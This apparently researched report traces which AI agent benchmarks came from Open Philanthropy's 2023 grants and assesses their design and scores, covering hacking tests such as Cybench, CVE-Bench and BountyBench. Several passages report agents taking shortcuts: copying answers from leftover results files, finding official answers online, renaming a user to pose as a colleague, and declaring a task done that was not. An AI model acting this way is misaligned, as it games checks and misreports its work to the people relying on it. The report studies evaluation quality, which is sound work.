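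By that count, research and cybersecurity, which correspond to two of Open Philanthropy's three concerns, together received 85% of the money. The third concern, that agents might replace people in common professions, received the other 15%. More than half of that 15% went to software engineering, through Narasimhan's group and Koushik Sen's team at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy, Sen's team planned to use its own Repository2Environment framework. Only the Carnegie Mellon award mentions managers or accountants, and none of the 21 awards is for customer service, sales or teaching.

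It is unclear from the awards whether Open Philanthropy chose this balance or received few good proposals for benchmarks of ordinary office work. Software engineering is also relevant to more than one concern, because an agent that writes good software can help with AI research.

### Universities, nonprofits and small firms

Thirteen of the awards, worth $13.6 million, went to twelve universities. Three nonprofits (FutureHouse, the Center for Open Science and the Forecasting Research Institute) received $4.7 million, most of it for FutureHouse. The remaining $2.2 million went to three small private ventures (Algorithmic Research Group, Straumli and Harmony Intelligence) and to Kenney and Kang as individuals.

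Some universities received their grants indirectly. The Illinois award went to the University of Illinois Foundation, and Cambridge's went to Cambridge in America, the university's US fundraising body. Four European universities received $2.1 million in total. Open Philanthropy's *Friedrich Schiller University Jena — Analytical Chemistry Benchmark* lists the original amount of Jena's two-year award as €786,060.

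Open Philanthropy warned in the companion request that grants to for-profit organisations were legally and logistically harder to make and might take longer. A university team also has reasons to apply that a company lacks, since it can publish the benchmark as a research paper and employ doctoral students on it. But researchers earn credit mainly for the first paper, so academic teams are not an obvious choice for maintaining a benchmark for years.

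Kang was the only professor to receive money from the 21 awards both through his university and in his own name. His second award followed the Illinois grant and was for two more years of work on hacking benchmarks, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. The two awards total $1,065,000.

Some recipients had also commented on a draft of the request. Coefficient Giving thanks thirteen people for their comments, including Liang and Tramèr, who later led awards worth $3.07 million, or 15% of the traceable total. Hashimoto and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute also commented. Funders need advice from people who know the subject, and in a young field the best advisers are often the strongest applicants. But people who comment on the criteria learn early what the funder wants and may steer the criteria towards their own work. The published descriptions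 don't suggest that Open Philanthropy judged these proposals differently, but they contain too little about how it chose between applicants to be sure.

### The companion request

Open Philanthropy opened the companion request on the same day as the benchmark request. It closed the companion request on 3 May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, a twelfth of what it spent on benchmarks.

The request covered many kinds of project, including randomised trials, in which researchers give an AI tool to some people at random and compare their work with that of the others. Open Philanthropy cited a GitHub study in which programmers with the company's Copilot assistant wrote a small web server in about one hour instead of two, and a Harvard Business School paper in which consultants using GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but some worse. It also suggested polls with proper random sampling,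 interviews with people who deploy agents at work, large collections of real cases, and a single place to gather figures such as the revenue of AI products and the results of the new agent benchmarks.

Open Philanthropy was especially interested in conditional forecasts, in which experts predict what would happen in the world if AI systems reached a certain benchmark score. For example, an economist might forecast how many bookkeepers American firms would employ in 2030 if an agent passed 80% of the tasks in an accounting benchmark. Such forecasts could provide an advance agreement about what a score would mean, which the benchmark request lacked.

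The difference in spending partly reflects how Open Philanthropy ran the two requests. It asked applicants whose ideas suited both to use the benchmark request, and warned that it was more likely to reject proposals under the companion request and might take longer to process those it funded. It expected the companion request, which was broader, to attract proposals of more uneven value. When it closed that request, the only project it named was a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. In a newsletter from about the end of 2024, where it also announced the Jena and Maryland awards, Open Philanthropy described a similar panel that would estimate the likelihood of potentially harmful abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's $100,000 in the first table is separate, because it came from the benchmark request and was for a test of how well LLMs forecast.

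### Matching benchmarks to grants

A shared subject and professor are not enough to link a benchmark to one of these awards, since researchers run several projects at once and may have started the benchmark before the money arrived. A sound rule is to credit a benchmark to a grant only if the paper's acknowledgements mention the funder's support or the funder names the benchmark. In practice the evidence nearly always has to come from the acknowledgements, because the 21 descriptions give the subject of each benchmark but never its title. Berkeley's Repository2Environment is the name of a tool for building a benchmark.

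The rule will miss benchmarks whose makers forgot to thank the funder, and it can also credit the wrong grant. If Kang thanks Open Philanthropy in a paper on hacking, the money could have come from either of his awards. An acknowledgement also doesn't show how much of the work the grant paid for, and a laboratory with other income might have built the same benchmark without it.

Some results may not exist yet, because the Jena award runs for two years from October 2024 and Kang's second award runs until about spring 2027.

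## Which cyber and biology benchmarks did the grants produce?

The grants for cybersecurity and biology led to at least four published benchmarks. Stanford's Cybench and BountyBench and the University of Illinois's CVE-Bench test hacking skills, while FutureHouse's LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use in research. All four teams thank Open Philanthropy for its support. In its 2025 request, Open Philanthropy named Cybench and LAB-Bench as products of the 2023 call.

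| Benchmark | Published | Likely grant | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | July 2024 | FutureHouse, March 2024 | Team thanks Open Philanthropy, which also names the benchmark |
| Cybench | August 2024 | Stanford, July 2024 | Team thanks Open Philanthropy, which also names the benchmark |
| CVE-Bench | March 2025 | Illinois, January 2024 | Team thanks Open Philanthropy |
| BountyBench | May 2025 | Stanford, July 2024 | Team thanks Open Philanthropy |
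| BixBench | March 2025 | FutureHouse, March 2024 | Same recipient and subject, but the announcement names no funder |
| LABBench2 | February 2026 | None confirmed | Came from another organisation, which thanks only its contractors |

Daniel Kang's first award, the Illinois grant, almost certainly paid for CVE-Bench, because the benchmark came out a month before his second award.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is harder to attribute to the grant, because its 40 tasks were published only a month after the date of Stanford's award. Payment usually took weeks after approval, so the money may have reached Stanford after the paper came out. Open Philanthropy may have promised the money earlier, or Good Ventures may record a late stage of the process as the award date. Either way, its 27 authors must have done most of the work before July 2024. The grant probably paid for the end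 of the work on Cybench and for what came next. BountyBench, which came out ten months after the award, is more clearly a product of the grant.

### Cybench

Zhang and colleagues took their 40 capture-the-flag exercises from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They chose recent ones to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. The agent runs commands on a standard Linux machine and reads the results. It scores 1 if it finds the hidden string and 0 otherwise. The team also wrote a working solution for every exercise, because many published exercises cannot be set up or solved.

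The measure of difficulty is "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took during the competition. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This human baseline was easy to obtain because the competitions had already recorded the times. It is rough because some competitions attract stronger teams than others, and because it gives the best result among many teams, so a typical professional would probably need longer. It also doesn't give a human success rate to compare with a model's score.

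Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at launch, solving 17.5% of the exercises with a single attempt at each. GPT-4o solved 12.5%, two exercises fewer, and Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview each solved 10%. Without hints, no model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

Because most exercises were too hard, Zhang and colleagues also broke them into smaller questions. One exercise, about a login page, has five questions. The first is which file contains the account details, and the last is what the hidden string is. GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, including the last, so it scored 80%. Partial credit changed the ranking of the models. o1-preview had the highest average, at 46.8%, compared with 43.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it finished only four whole exercises while Sonnet finished seven.

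### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) used real flaws instead of contest exercises. Its name refers to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known software flaws. The team looked at flaws published over six weeks in May and June 2024 and kept the 40 that it could reproduce, that were in free, open-source web applications, and that had a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. For each one, the team spent 5 to 24 hours setting up a working copy of the application on an isolated system and carrying out the attack.

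The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as making the site unresponsive, copying protected data or gaining an administrator's powers. A program automatically checks for all eight. Each task has a "zero-day" version, in which the agent gets no information about the flaw, and a "one-day" version, in which it gets the short public description. There is no human baseline, but the hours the team spent give a loose upper limit on how long an expert would need, since they include setting up the application.

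The paper reports its launch scores inconsistently. The abstract says that agents could exploit up to 13% of the flaws. The introduction gives 13% for the one-day version, but the results section gives 13% for the zero-day version and 25% for the one-day version. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on hacking agents, lists the original results as no higher than 10% and 12.5%. Five flaws out of 40 is 12.5%, which rounds to 13%, so the abstract, the introduction and *CyberEvolver* agree on the best score. The 25% is probably a mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft.

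Zhu and colleagues also ran the Stanford team's agent program for Cybench, which solved only one of the one-day tasks (2.5%) in five attempts. They attribute the low score to the program's design, which suits exercises with a clear target, whereas their tasks require a lot of exploration. This is some evidence that skill at contest exercises transfers poorly to real software, at least without a different agent program.

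An agent can also succeed without finding the flaw the task is about. In one case, an agent had a description of a flaw in a payroll system but got in through an easier weakness in the login form. A real attacker would do the same, so counting this as a success seems right, but it makes a task's difficulty depend on the application's weakest point rather than on the flaw the team chose.

In addition to Open Philanthropy's support, the team acknowledges funding from Schmidt Sciences and help developing the benchmark from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

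### BountyBench

Many companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report flaws in their software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws, from 25 open-source systems, that earned their finders between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw provides three tasks, for 120 in total. The agent has to find a flaw without being told what it is, attack one described in a report, or repair one. Several members of the team had also worked on Cybench.

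Finding flaws is the hardest of the three to grade, because an agent may find something that the team did not expect. The main check is to run the agent's attack on the flawed software and on a version in which the team has repaired a particular flaw. If the attack works only on the flawed version, the agent must have used that flaw. The check covers only flaws that the team has added to the system, so an agent that finds a new one may get no credit.

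| Task | Best agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | OpenAI's Codex program with o3 | 12.5% |
| Attack a known flaw | Custom program with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% |
| Repair a known flaw | OpenAI's Codex program with o3 or o4-mini | 90% |

Each agent had up to three attempts at a task. The team controls difficulty by giving the agent no information, the general type of flaw, the type plus the report's title, or the full report. As agents improve, the team expects to rely on the levels with less information.

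There is no timed human baseline. The bounties partly fill the gap, since each is a price someone paid for the work. However, the paper's totals of $69,508 for repairs and $9,700 for flaws found combine the results of all eight agents, so they count the same flaw several times. The best single agent repaired flaws worth $14,422, which is less than the largest bounty, so it seems that no agent found or repaired the most valuable flaw, a gap that the 90% success rate does not reflect.

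Refusals may also have lowered some scores, since counting a refusal as a failure makes an agent look less capable than it is. Codex with o3 refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds.

### LAB-Bench and BixBench

LAB-Bench contains 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Rodriques (2024) describes them as tests of the tasks that research requires rather than knowledge. They cover finding information in papers and databases, reading figures and tables, working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory procedures. The hardest category has 41 "cloning scenarios", multi-step problems about planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA. FutureHouse expected each one to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. It published 80% of the questions and kept the rest private to check later whether models had trained on the published ones.

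Human experts also answered the questions, and at launch they did much better than every model in nearly every category. The one exception was reading tables, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on precision, which counts only the questions a model chose to answer.

In the comparison, people could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had none, which put the models at a disadvantage in the four categories that depend on searching or specialised software. The cloning scenarios favoured the models instead, because they were so laborious that the human experts often did not bother to answer them. Rodriques warned that the human score might be unreasonably low. A model can therefore pass the human score more easily on the hardest part of LAB-Bench than on some of the simpler parts.

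LAB-Bench also fits poorly with the 2023 call's rule that teams test agents, because its first results came from LLMs that only answered questions. FutureHouse's grant ran for two years, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* (2024), so Open Philanthropy may have expected agent tests later in the project.

FutureHouse's next benchmark, BixBench, would have fitted the call much better. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes 53 real data analyses collected from specialists in bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data. Each analysis comes with its original question, data and code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted research questions from the analyses, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected each one, leaving 296 questions. An agent has to work through the data and write its own answer.

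BixBench appeared a year into FutureHouse's grant and covers the same subject, so Open Philanthropy probably helped to pay for it, but the announcement does not mention a funder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 9%. When the agents could choose from a list of answers, they did barely better than random guessing. The benchmark had no human baseline at launch, though the team planned to add one.

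### Use in testing before release

The UK and US AI Safety Institutes used both LAB-Bench and Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release, according to Open Philanthropy. That version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024, three months after LAB-Bench and two months after Cybench. Zhang and colleagues write in *BountyBench* that Cybench was the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark the institutes used in such tests.

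Developers also used the benchmarks and reported results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic ran Cybench on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. OpenAI rewrote LAB-Bench's questions on laboratory procedures to make models answer in their own words, and used them to test o1. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 still included LAB-Bench results in November 2025 (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, *LABBench2*, 2026). In February 2026 OpenAI reported a CVE-Bench score for GPT-5.3-Codex. It is unconfirmed whether the institutes still run LAB-Bench or Cybench on new models.

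The institutes and companies probably adopted these benchmarks partly because they were easy to add to their own private tests. The benchmarks are public, a program grades the answers, and a full run of CVE-Bench cost less than $100 at launch. This makes their use weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a company can report a benchmark in a system card without the result affecting its decision to release the model.

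### How quickly the scores rose

| Benchmark | Best result at launch | Later result | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | Below humans on nearly every measure, July 2024 | Human level or better in 2 of 5 categories, October 2024 | 3 |
| Cybench | 17.5%, August 2024 | — | — |
| CVE-Bench | About 12.5%, March 2025 | 90%, February 2026 | 11 |
| BixBench | 17%, March 2025 | — | — |
| BountyBench | 12.5% to 90%, depending on the task, May 2025 | — | — |

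A dash means that a comparable later score is unconfirmed.

CVE-Bench shows the sharpest rise, though the two scores were not measured in the same way. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex would still have scored about 77% if it had failed the other six. OpenAI also used the first version of the benchmark. According to *CyberEvolver*, later auditing found faults in how that version judged success. Kang's group has since corrected them and replaced one of the eight goals. A stricter grader might therefore reject some of the attacks counted in the 90% score.

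The low launch score also exaggerates the rise, because Zhu and colleagues ran only GPT-4o although stronger models such as o1 were already available. Launch papers and system cards often allow different numbers of attempts, so a reader who compares their scores directly can mistake extra tries for extra ability. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Together, these factors probably don't explain most of the increase from five flaws to about thirty.

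Models reached human level sooner on LAB-Bench, though the human scores partly reflected the test itself. In October 2024 the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat people in two of the five categories that the institutes used. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which compares 27 models, found that the best ones had overtaken the experts on the cloning scenarios, even without tools. Laurent and colleagues agree that models have passed the human score there, but they repeat Rodriques's warning that this score may be low.

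Several of LAB-Bench's makers now work at Edison Scientific, which built a harder version called LABBench2. The LABBench2 paper does not mention Open Philanthropy in its acknowledgements. The new benchmark has about 1,900 tasks and replaces the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. LAB-Bench gave models a figure from a paper and asked a question about it, while LABBench2 may require them to find the paper and the figure themselves. The cloning tasks now require a complete experimental plan, which a program checks by simulating the result.

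Models that had come close to the maximum on parts of LAB-Bench were 26 to 46 percentage points less accurate on LABBench2, depending on the model and the type of task. Rodriques had suggested in 2024 that high accuracy on LAB-Bench's cloning scenarios would probably be enough for an AI system to be useful to molecular biologists. That may still be true, because "useful" is a modest standard. But the size of the drop suggests that much of the difficulty of research lies in what LAB-Bench left out, such as finding the right source and handling long DNA sequences without errors. *LABBench2* (Laurent 2026) also calls BixBench a "somewhat lacking" first attempt, so FutureHouse's former staff do not regard the problem it addressed as solved either.

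BountyBench was already partly saturated when it was released. With a score of 90%, the repair tasks can no longer distinguish the best agents from better ones. That score may also overstate the agents' ability, because the automatic checks can miss a repair that breaks another part of the software. The detection tasks left far more room for improvement, which is why the team varied the information that agents receive.

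### How they meet the 2023 criteria

BountyBench comes closest to what Open Philanthropy asked for. Its tasks have strong construct validity because they use real software, real flaws and work that people have been paid for. CVE-Bench also uses real flaws, but it withholds publicly available application code from its agents, so they know less than a real attacker could. The Stanford team makes this criticism in *BountyBench* and has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the point is sound. The team also says that the key limitation of Cybench, its own earlier benchmark, is that contest exercises are not real-world tasks.

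LAB-Bench is weaker here because its questions are multiple-choice. They cover subjects from real research, but biologists don't work by choosing from listed answers, and a model can raise its score by ruling out the unlikely ones.

Open Philanthropy's threshold for consequential tasks is a few hours of an expert's time. Cybench easily passes, since its hardest exercise took the best team more than a day. CVE-Bench and BountyBench probably pass, though neither team timed experts. Their consequences are also clearer, because an agent that could break into most applications with critical flaws would be dangerous however long the tasks took an expert. LAB-Bench clearly falls short, since its hardest questions take an expert upwards of ten minutes and most of the others are easier.

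Cybench has the best design for continuity. Its tasks are spread fairly evenly over a very wide range of difficulty, and the fastest human solve times predicted well which ones models could solve. However, it has only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points and small differences between models mean little. CVE-Bench lacks this range. It includes only critical flaws and grades every task pass or fail. Its score rose from about one in eight to nine in ten in under a year, the kind of jump that Open Philanthropy had hoped to avoid.

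### Grants without a confirmed benchmark

Four of the security awards, to New York University, the University of Maryland, ETH Zürich and Straumli, cannot yet be matched to a published test. Together they account for just over half of the cybersecurity money. The teams may still have produced something. Maryland's award dates from around the end of 2024 and, according to Open Philanthropy, runs for two years, so its results may still be to come.

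Good Ventures' 2024 grant to New York University for an LLM cybersecurity benchmark is very unlikely to have funded the NYU CTF Dataset, a well-known set of student hacking exercises that researchers there published the same year. None of the three project leaders named in *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) is among the dataset's authors. The dataset was also already public when Cybench came out in August 2024, a month after the award date.

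Some teams may have kept their tests private on purpose. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that testers had privately used other tasks from the 2023 call, but it did not say whose tasks they were. One good reason to keep hacking tests private is that publishing them may help attackers. However, outsiders cannot check whether a private test is good, or whether it exists.

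## Which benchmarks of software, office and research work did the grants produce?

Open Philanthropy's remaining grants led to one well-documented benchmark of office work, TheAgentCompany. They also helped pay to correct CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun published research, and probably paid for RExBench, in which agents carry out new experiments that build on published papers. They may also have led to SWE-bench Multimodal, a test of software repair that involves images. Some of the money went to work other than benchmarks, namely a tool for running other teams' tests and, most likely, a study in which experts judged research ideas written by an LLM.

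| Work | First published | Likely grant | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | December 2024 | Carnegie Mellon, March 2024 | Team thanks Open Philanthropy for a grant |
| CORE-Bench, first version | September 2024 | None confirmed | Team thanks no foundation |
| CORE-Bench, corrected version | June 2026 | Princeton (Narayanan) | Team thanks Coefficient Giving |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | October 2025 | Princeton (Narayanan) | Team thanks Open Philanthropy |
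| RExBench | June 2025 | Boston University, July 2024 | Both project leaders are authors, and the subject matches |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | October 2024 | Princeton (Narasimhan), May 2024 | Only the subject and date fit |
| Study of LLM research ideas | September 2024 | Stanford (Hashimoto) | Project leader is an author, and the subject and method match |

The links between grants and benchmarks are hardest to trace at Princeton. Open Philanthropy gave Arvind Narayanan an award for a benchmark of AI research ability, and he co-wrote three papers with different acknowledgements. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges computing support from Princeton and OpenAI and mentions no foundation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, from the same group, acknowledges Open Philanthropy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which corrects CORE-Bench,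 acknowledges Coefficient Giving. However, Daniel Kang and Percy Liang, who led other awards, also co-wrote the leaderboard paper, so its funding may have come from more than one grant. The Princeton award probably did more to maintain and correct CORE-Bench than to create it.

### TheAgentCompany

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) wanted the tasks in *TheAgentCompany*, their simulated software firm, to be economically important, so they started from a US Department of Labor database of occupations. They estimated the value of each occupation's work by multiplying the number of workers by the median salary, and excluded jobs that need a lot of physical labour, such as nursing. A software firm suited the remaining jobs because it employs developers, managers and financial staff. They then wrote the 175 tasks, drawing on the database, their own work experience and suggestions from language models.

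The agent has a browser, a code editor and a command line. The firm has internal websites for code, shared files, project planning and chat. The agent can use the chat program to question its colleagues, which are LLMs playing characters such as a chief technology officer. Everything runs on the tester's own machines and resets after each task, so later teams can test their agents under the same conditions.

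Each task consists of checkpoints worth a set number of points. Short programs check most of them, such as whether the agent has copied some code and started a server. An LLM grades more open-ended work against criteria that the team wrote. The grader and the simulated colleagues both run on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using a fixed model keeps scores comparable, but it makes the benchmark depend on a commercial product that Anthropic can withdraw.

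The formula for partial credit gives half the weight to progress and half to finishing:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if the agent earned every point, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 9 points out of 10 scores 0.45, and one that earns all 10 scores 1. An agent that nearly finishes every task but completes none therefore cannot average more than 0.5, which avoids much of the trouble with plain partial credit.

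Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the twelve models, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so it did not come close to completing most of them. It cost about $4.20 a task, or roughly $735 for all 175.

Agents did much better at software engineering than at administrative, financial and data-science tasks, where many models completed nothing. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding because popular benchmarks measure it and much code is public, while companies keep administrative and financial records private. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and would probably have been lower with more bookkeeping.

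Some agents failed in strange ways. One could not find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it renamed another user after that colleague. Another asked a colleague whom it should meet next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Agents that read web pages as text also got stuck on a welcome message that they had to close.

The team lacked the resources to measure a human baseline, so it is unclear how 30.3% compares with a person's score. It is also unclear whether any task would take an expert a few hours, the length sought in the 2023 call. The team acknowledges that its tasks are relatively simple and may differ from actual company work, and it warns against using the results to predict that AI will automate a whole job. Several team members had also helped build OpenHands, the agent program the team used for most of the tests.

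Other researchers have since used the simulated firm in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which tests agents that have a large set of ready-made tools. The paper's stated reasons for choosing TheAgentCompany are that it was closer to real applications than other benchmarks and that its four websites allowed far more kinds of action. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so its 30.3% score is a poor guide to what agents can do now, and a comparable score for the leading models of 2026 is unconfirmed.

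### CORE-Bench

A study is computationally reproducible if other people can run its code on its data and get the same results. Many studies are not reproducible even when the researchers have published their code and data. Siegel and colleagues examined a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers, and found that only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were completely reproducible.

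Checking one paper can take hours, so the team looked for papers whose code already worked. They chose 90 of the 5,090 packages then on Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish code together with the software it needs. The 90 came from computer science, medicine and social science, and their code had to run in under 45 minutes, among other requirements. Half were for developing agents and half for testing them.

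The team reproduced each paper by hand three times and wrote questions about the output, such as how accurate a model was at a certain stage of training. Where results vary between runs, the agent's answer must fall within a range calculated from the three manual runs. The agent solves a task only if it answers every question correctly, and each task has at least one question whose answer is nearly impossible to guess.

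Siegel and colleagues instead made three versions of each task, 270 in all. They tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, and CORE-Agent, their adaptation of it with hints about common mistakes. The table shows the results with GPT-4o on the 45 test papers.

| Level | What the agent receives | AutoGPT | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | 35.6% | 60.0% |
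| Medium | The code, with a file that sets up the right software | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code, the data and the researchers' own instructions | 6.7% | 21.5% |

The easy tasks are parts of the hard ones, which was one of the suggestions in the 2023 call. In 2024 the agents could already read results, and most of the remaining difficulty was in installing old software and working out what to run.

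The hard version has since become saturated. The researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that scored near the maximum after he corrected a few grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues then searched agents' logs and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. The errors included wrong answer keys, badly written questions and unsolvable tasks. A typical shortcut was to copy the answer from a results file left among the code.

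These faults were hard to find earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. They also distort old scores, since a wrong answer key lowers a good agent's score and a shortcut raises a poor agent's score.

The corrected version has 39 tasks, 29 from the original 45 and ten new ones. It is no harder than the original, as Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 with CORE-Agent and several other agents missed only one. The scores varied much more with the agent program. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex program but 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Testing GPT-5.4 only with CORE-Agent would have suggested that the benchmark was far from saturated.

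Nadgir and colleagues also built a set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, to check whether agents had merely adapted to the original fields. Twelve versions of the Codex agent scored between 84.2% and 100%, which suggests that the skill carries over to other fields. But with so few tasks, a single one changes a score by more than five percentage points.

CORE-Bench takes its tasks only from reproducible papers, which are convenient to use but are not a typical sample of research. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises it for this and for including only 28 social-science papers. Siegel and colleagues had argued that irreproducible papers were unnecessary because the benchmark measures whether an agent can get the code's output, not whether the paper is right. That is a fair defence of the scoring, but it does not settle how useful the agents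 would be to a journal editor, who mainly wants to know which papers fail. A rival benchmark, REPRO-Bench, includes papers that reproduce badly and requires the agent to rate each one from 1 to 4.

Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether agents help people do this work. Five of them, all experienced in such tasks, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 25 attempts alone and 25 with GPT-5.4, in random order. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five solo attempts reached the three-hour limit and no assisted attempt did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work after a person had started it.

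The participants knew when they had an agent and were testing their own hypothesis, which may have affected their effort. They also had no independently verified results to compare with, so the experiment measured speed but not correctness. It still addresses Open Philanthropy's original question about real-world impact more directly than another accuracy score would. The corrected benchmark is still used to compare agents' cost and consistency, and the team plans to update it as new faults are found.

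### SWE-bench and RExBench

In 2023, Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton released SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair real faults reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded him a grant for a software-engineering benchmark that it did not name. The most likely result is *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which has 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, including tools for web design, maps and charts. The top system solved 12.2% of the tasks in 2024, and no comparable later score has been confirmed.

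SWE-bench has well-known faults. Nadgir and colleagues (2026) cite its impossible tasks as an example of how errors distort widely used benchmarks. OpenAI tried to address this in August 2024 by releasing SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked for solvability. These checks don't address leaks, since the original bugs and their fixes are public. Scores on SWE-bench have also bunched near the maximum, and another team has released a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

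SWE-bench Multimodal fixes only some of SWE-bench's problems. It uses a different programming language and different projects, so it can show when developers have tuned an agent to SWE-bench's Python tasks. But its tasks also come from existing projects, whose fixes may be in training data. Whether it also contains impossible tasks is unconfirmed.

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has a better defence against leaked solutions. It starts from 12 published research papers and has the agent implement an extension of each that tests a new hypothesis. Because the hypotheses are new, the published code should not contain the solutions, which is presumably why the team describes the benchmark as robust to contamination. A program runs the agent's code and checks whether the outcome meets set criteria.

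Edwards and colleagues tested 12 agents, and the best succeeded about 33% of the time. Even with hints written by people, the best result was below 44%. The benchmark was therefore far from saturated when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, although the team may have run its tests months earlier and only with two agent programs. The benchmark's weakness is that it has only 12 papers, so a few lucky runs can change the ranking.

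Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, who led the project described in Open Philanthropy's *Trustees of Boston University — LLM Research Benchmark*, both co-wrote the RExBench paper, which came out a year after the award.

### Research ideas judged by experts

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a year-long Stanford experiment that measured the quality of an LLM's research ideas, which no program can check. Open Philanthropy supported an experiment of this kind under Hashimoto. The award may have paid for this one, for a follow-up that the team was planning, or for both.

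The team recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, most of them doctoral students, to write one idea each. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or mathematics, and the LLM agent produced an idea on the same topic, so that differences in topic would not skew the comparison. All ideas followed one template, with a motivation, a method and a step-by-step plan for the experiments.

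The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but removing near-duplicates left only about 5% of them. It then ranked the ideas by repeatedly comparing two at a time. To test the ranking, the team gave the model pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Because the ranking was unreliable, the first author also picked a separate set of 49 of the LLM's ideas by hand.

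To keep reviewers from being biased by the LLM's style, another LLM rewrote all the ideas in the same style. The first author checked that the rewriting had not changed the content of the human ideas. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the LLM's were right only half the time, no better than chance. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, about two for each of the 147 ideas. They rated novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness from 1 to 10, and gave an overall score.

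The reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel than the human ones, by a statistically significant margin. The LLM's ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but there were too few reviews to be sure. These results do not show that the LLM was the better researcher. The human writers had ten days and received $300 each, so they may have kept their best ideas for their own papers. The study covered only research on prompting (how to word instructions to LLMs), and reviewers judged plans instead of results. Si and colleagues acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed a follow-up in which researchers would carry out the ideas.

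The team released the review scores, but others cannot use them alone to test a newer model. That would take a new round of reviews, preferably including the old human ideas in case the new reviewers are stricter. Going by the published rates, the first round cost about $27,000 in payments to participants, not counting the team's own time. That is affordable for an occasional study but hard to repeat for every new model.

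### A tool and the unconfirmed results

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a tool that runs nine existing benchmarks in a uniform way, including CORE-Bench and a small version of SWE-bench Verified. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, setting up one benchmark could previously take a person a week and now takes hours. Running one could take weeks and now also takes hours, because the tool uses hundreds of virtual machines at once.

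It has been most useful for finding faults in other people's tests. An LLM searched the records of the agents' work for suspicious behaviour, and the team checked a sample by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agents had found the official answers online. The standard agent program for TAU-bench, a simulation of an airline's customer service, contained some of the benchmark's tasks as examples, so the team threw out that program's results after spending a significant amount on the runs. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed either problem.

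The leaderboard also showed that more expensive agents are not always much more accurate. On one web benchmark, two agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points cost $171 and $1,577 to run. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not improve accuracy. In October 2025 the team planned to maintain and improve the leaderboard over the next two years, which is unusual for academic work of this kind.

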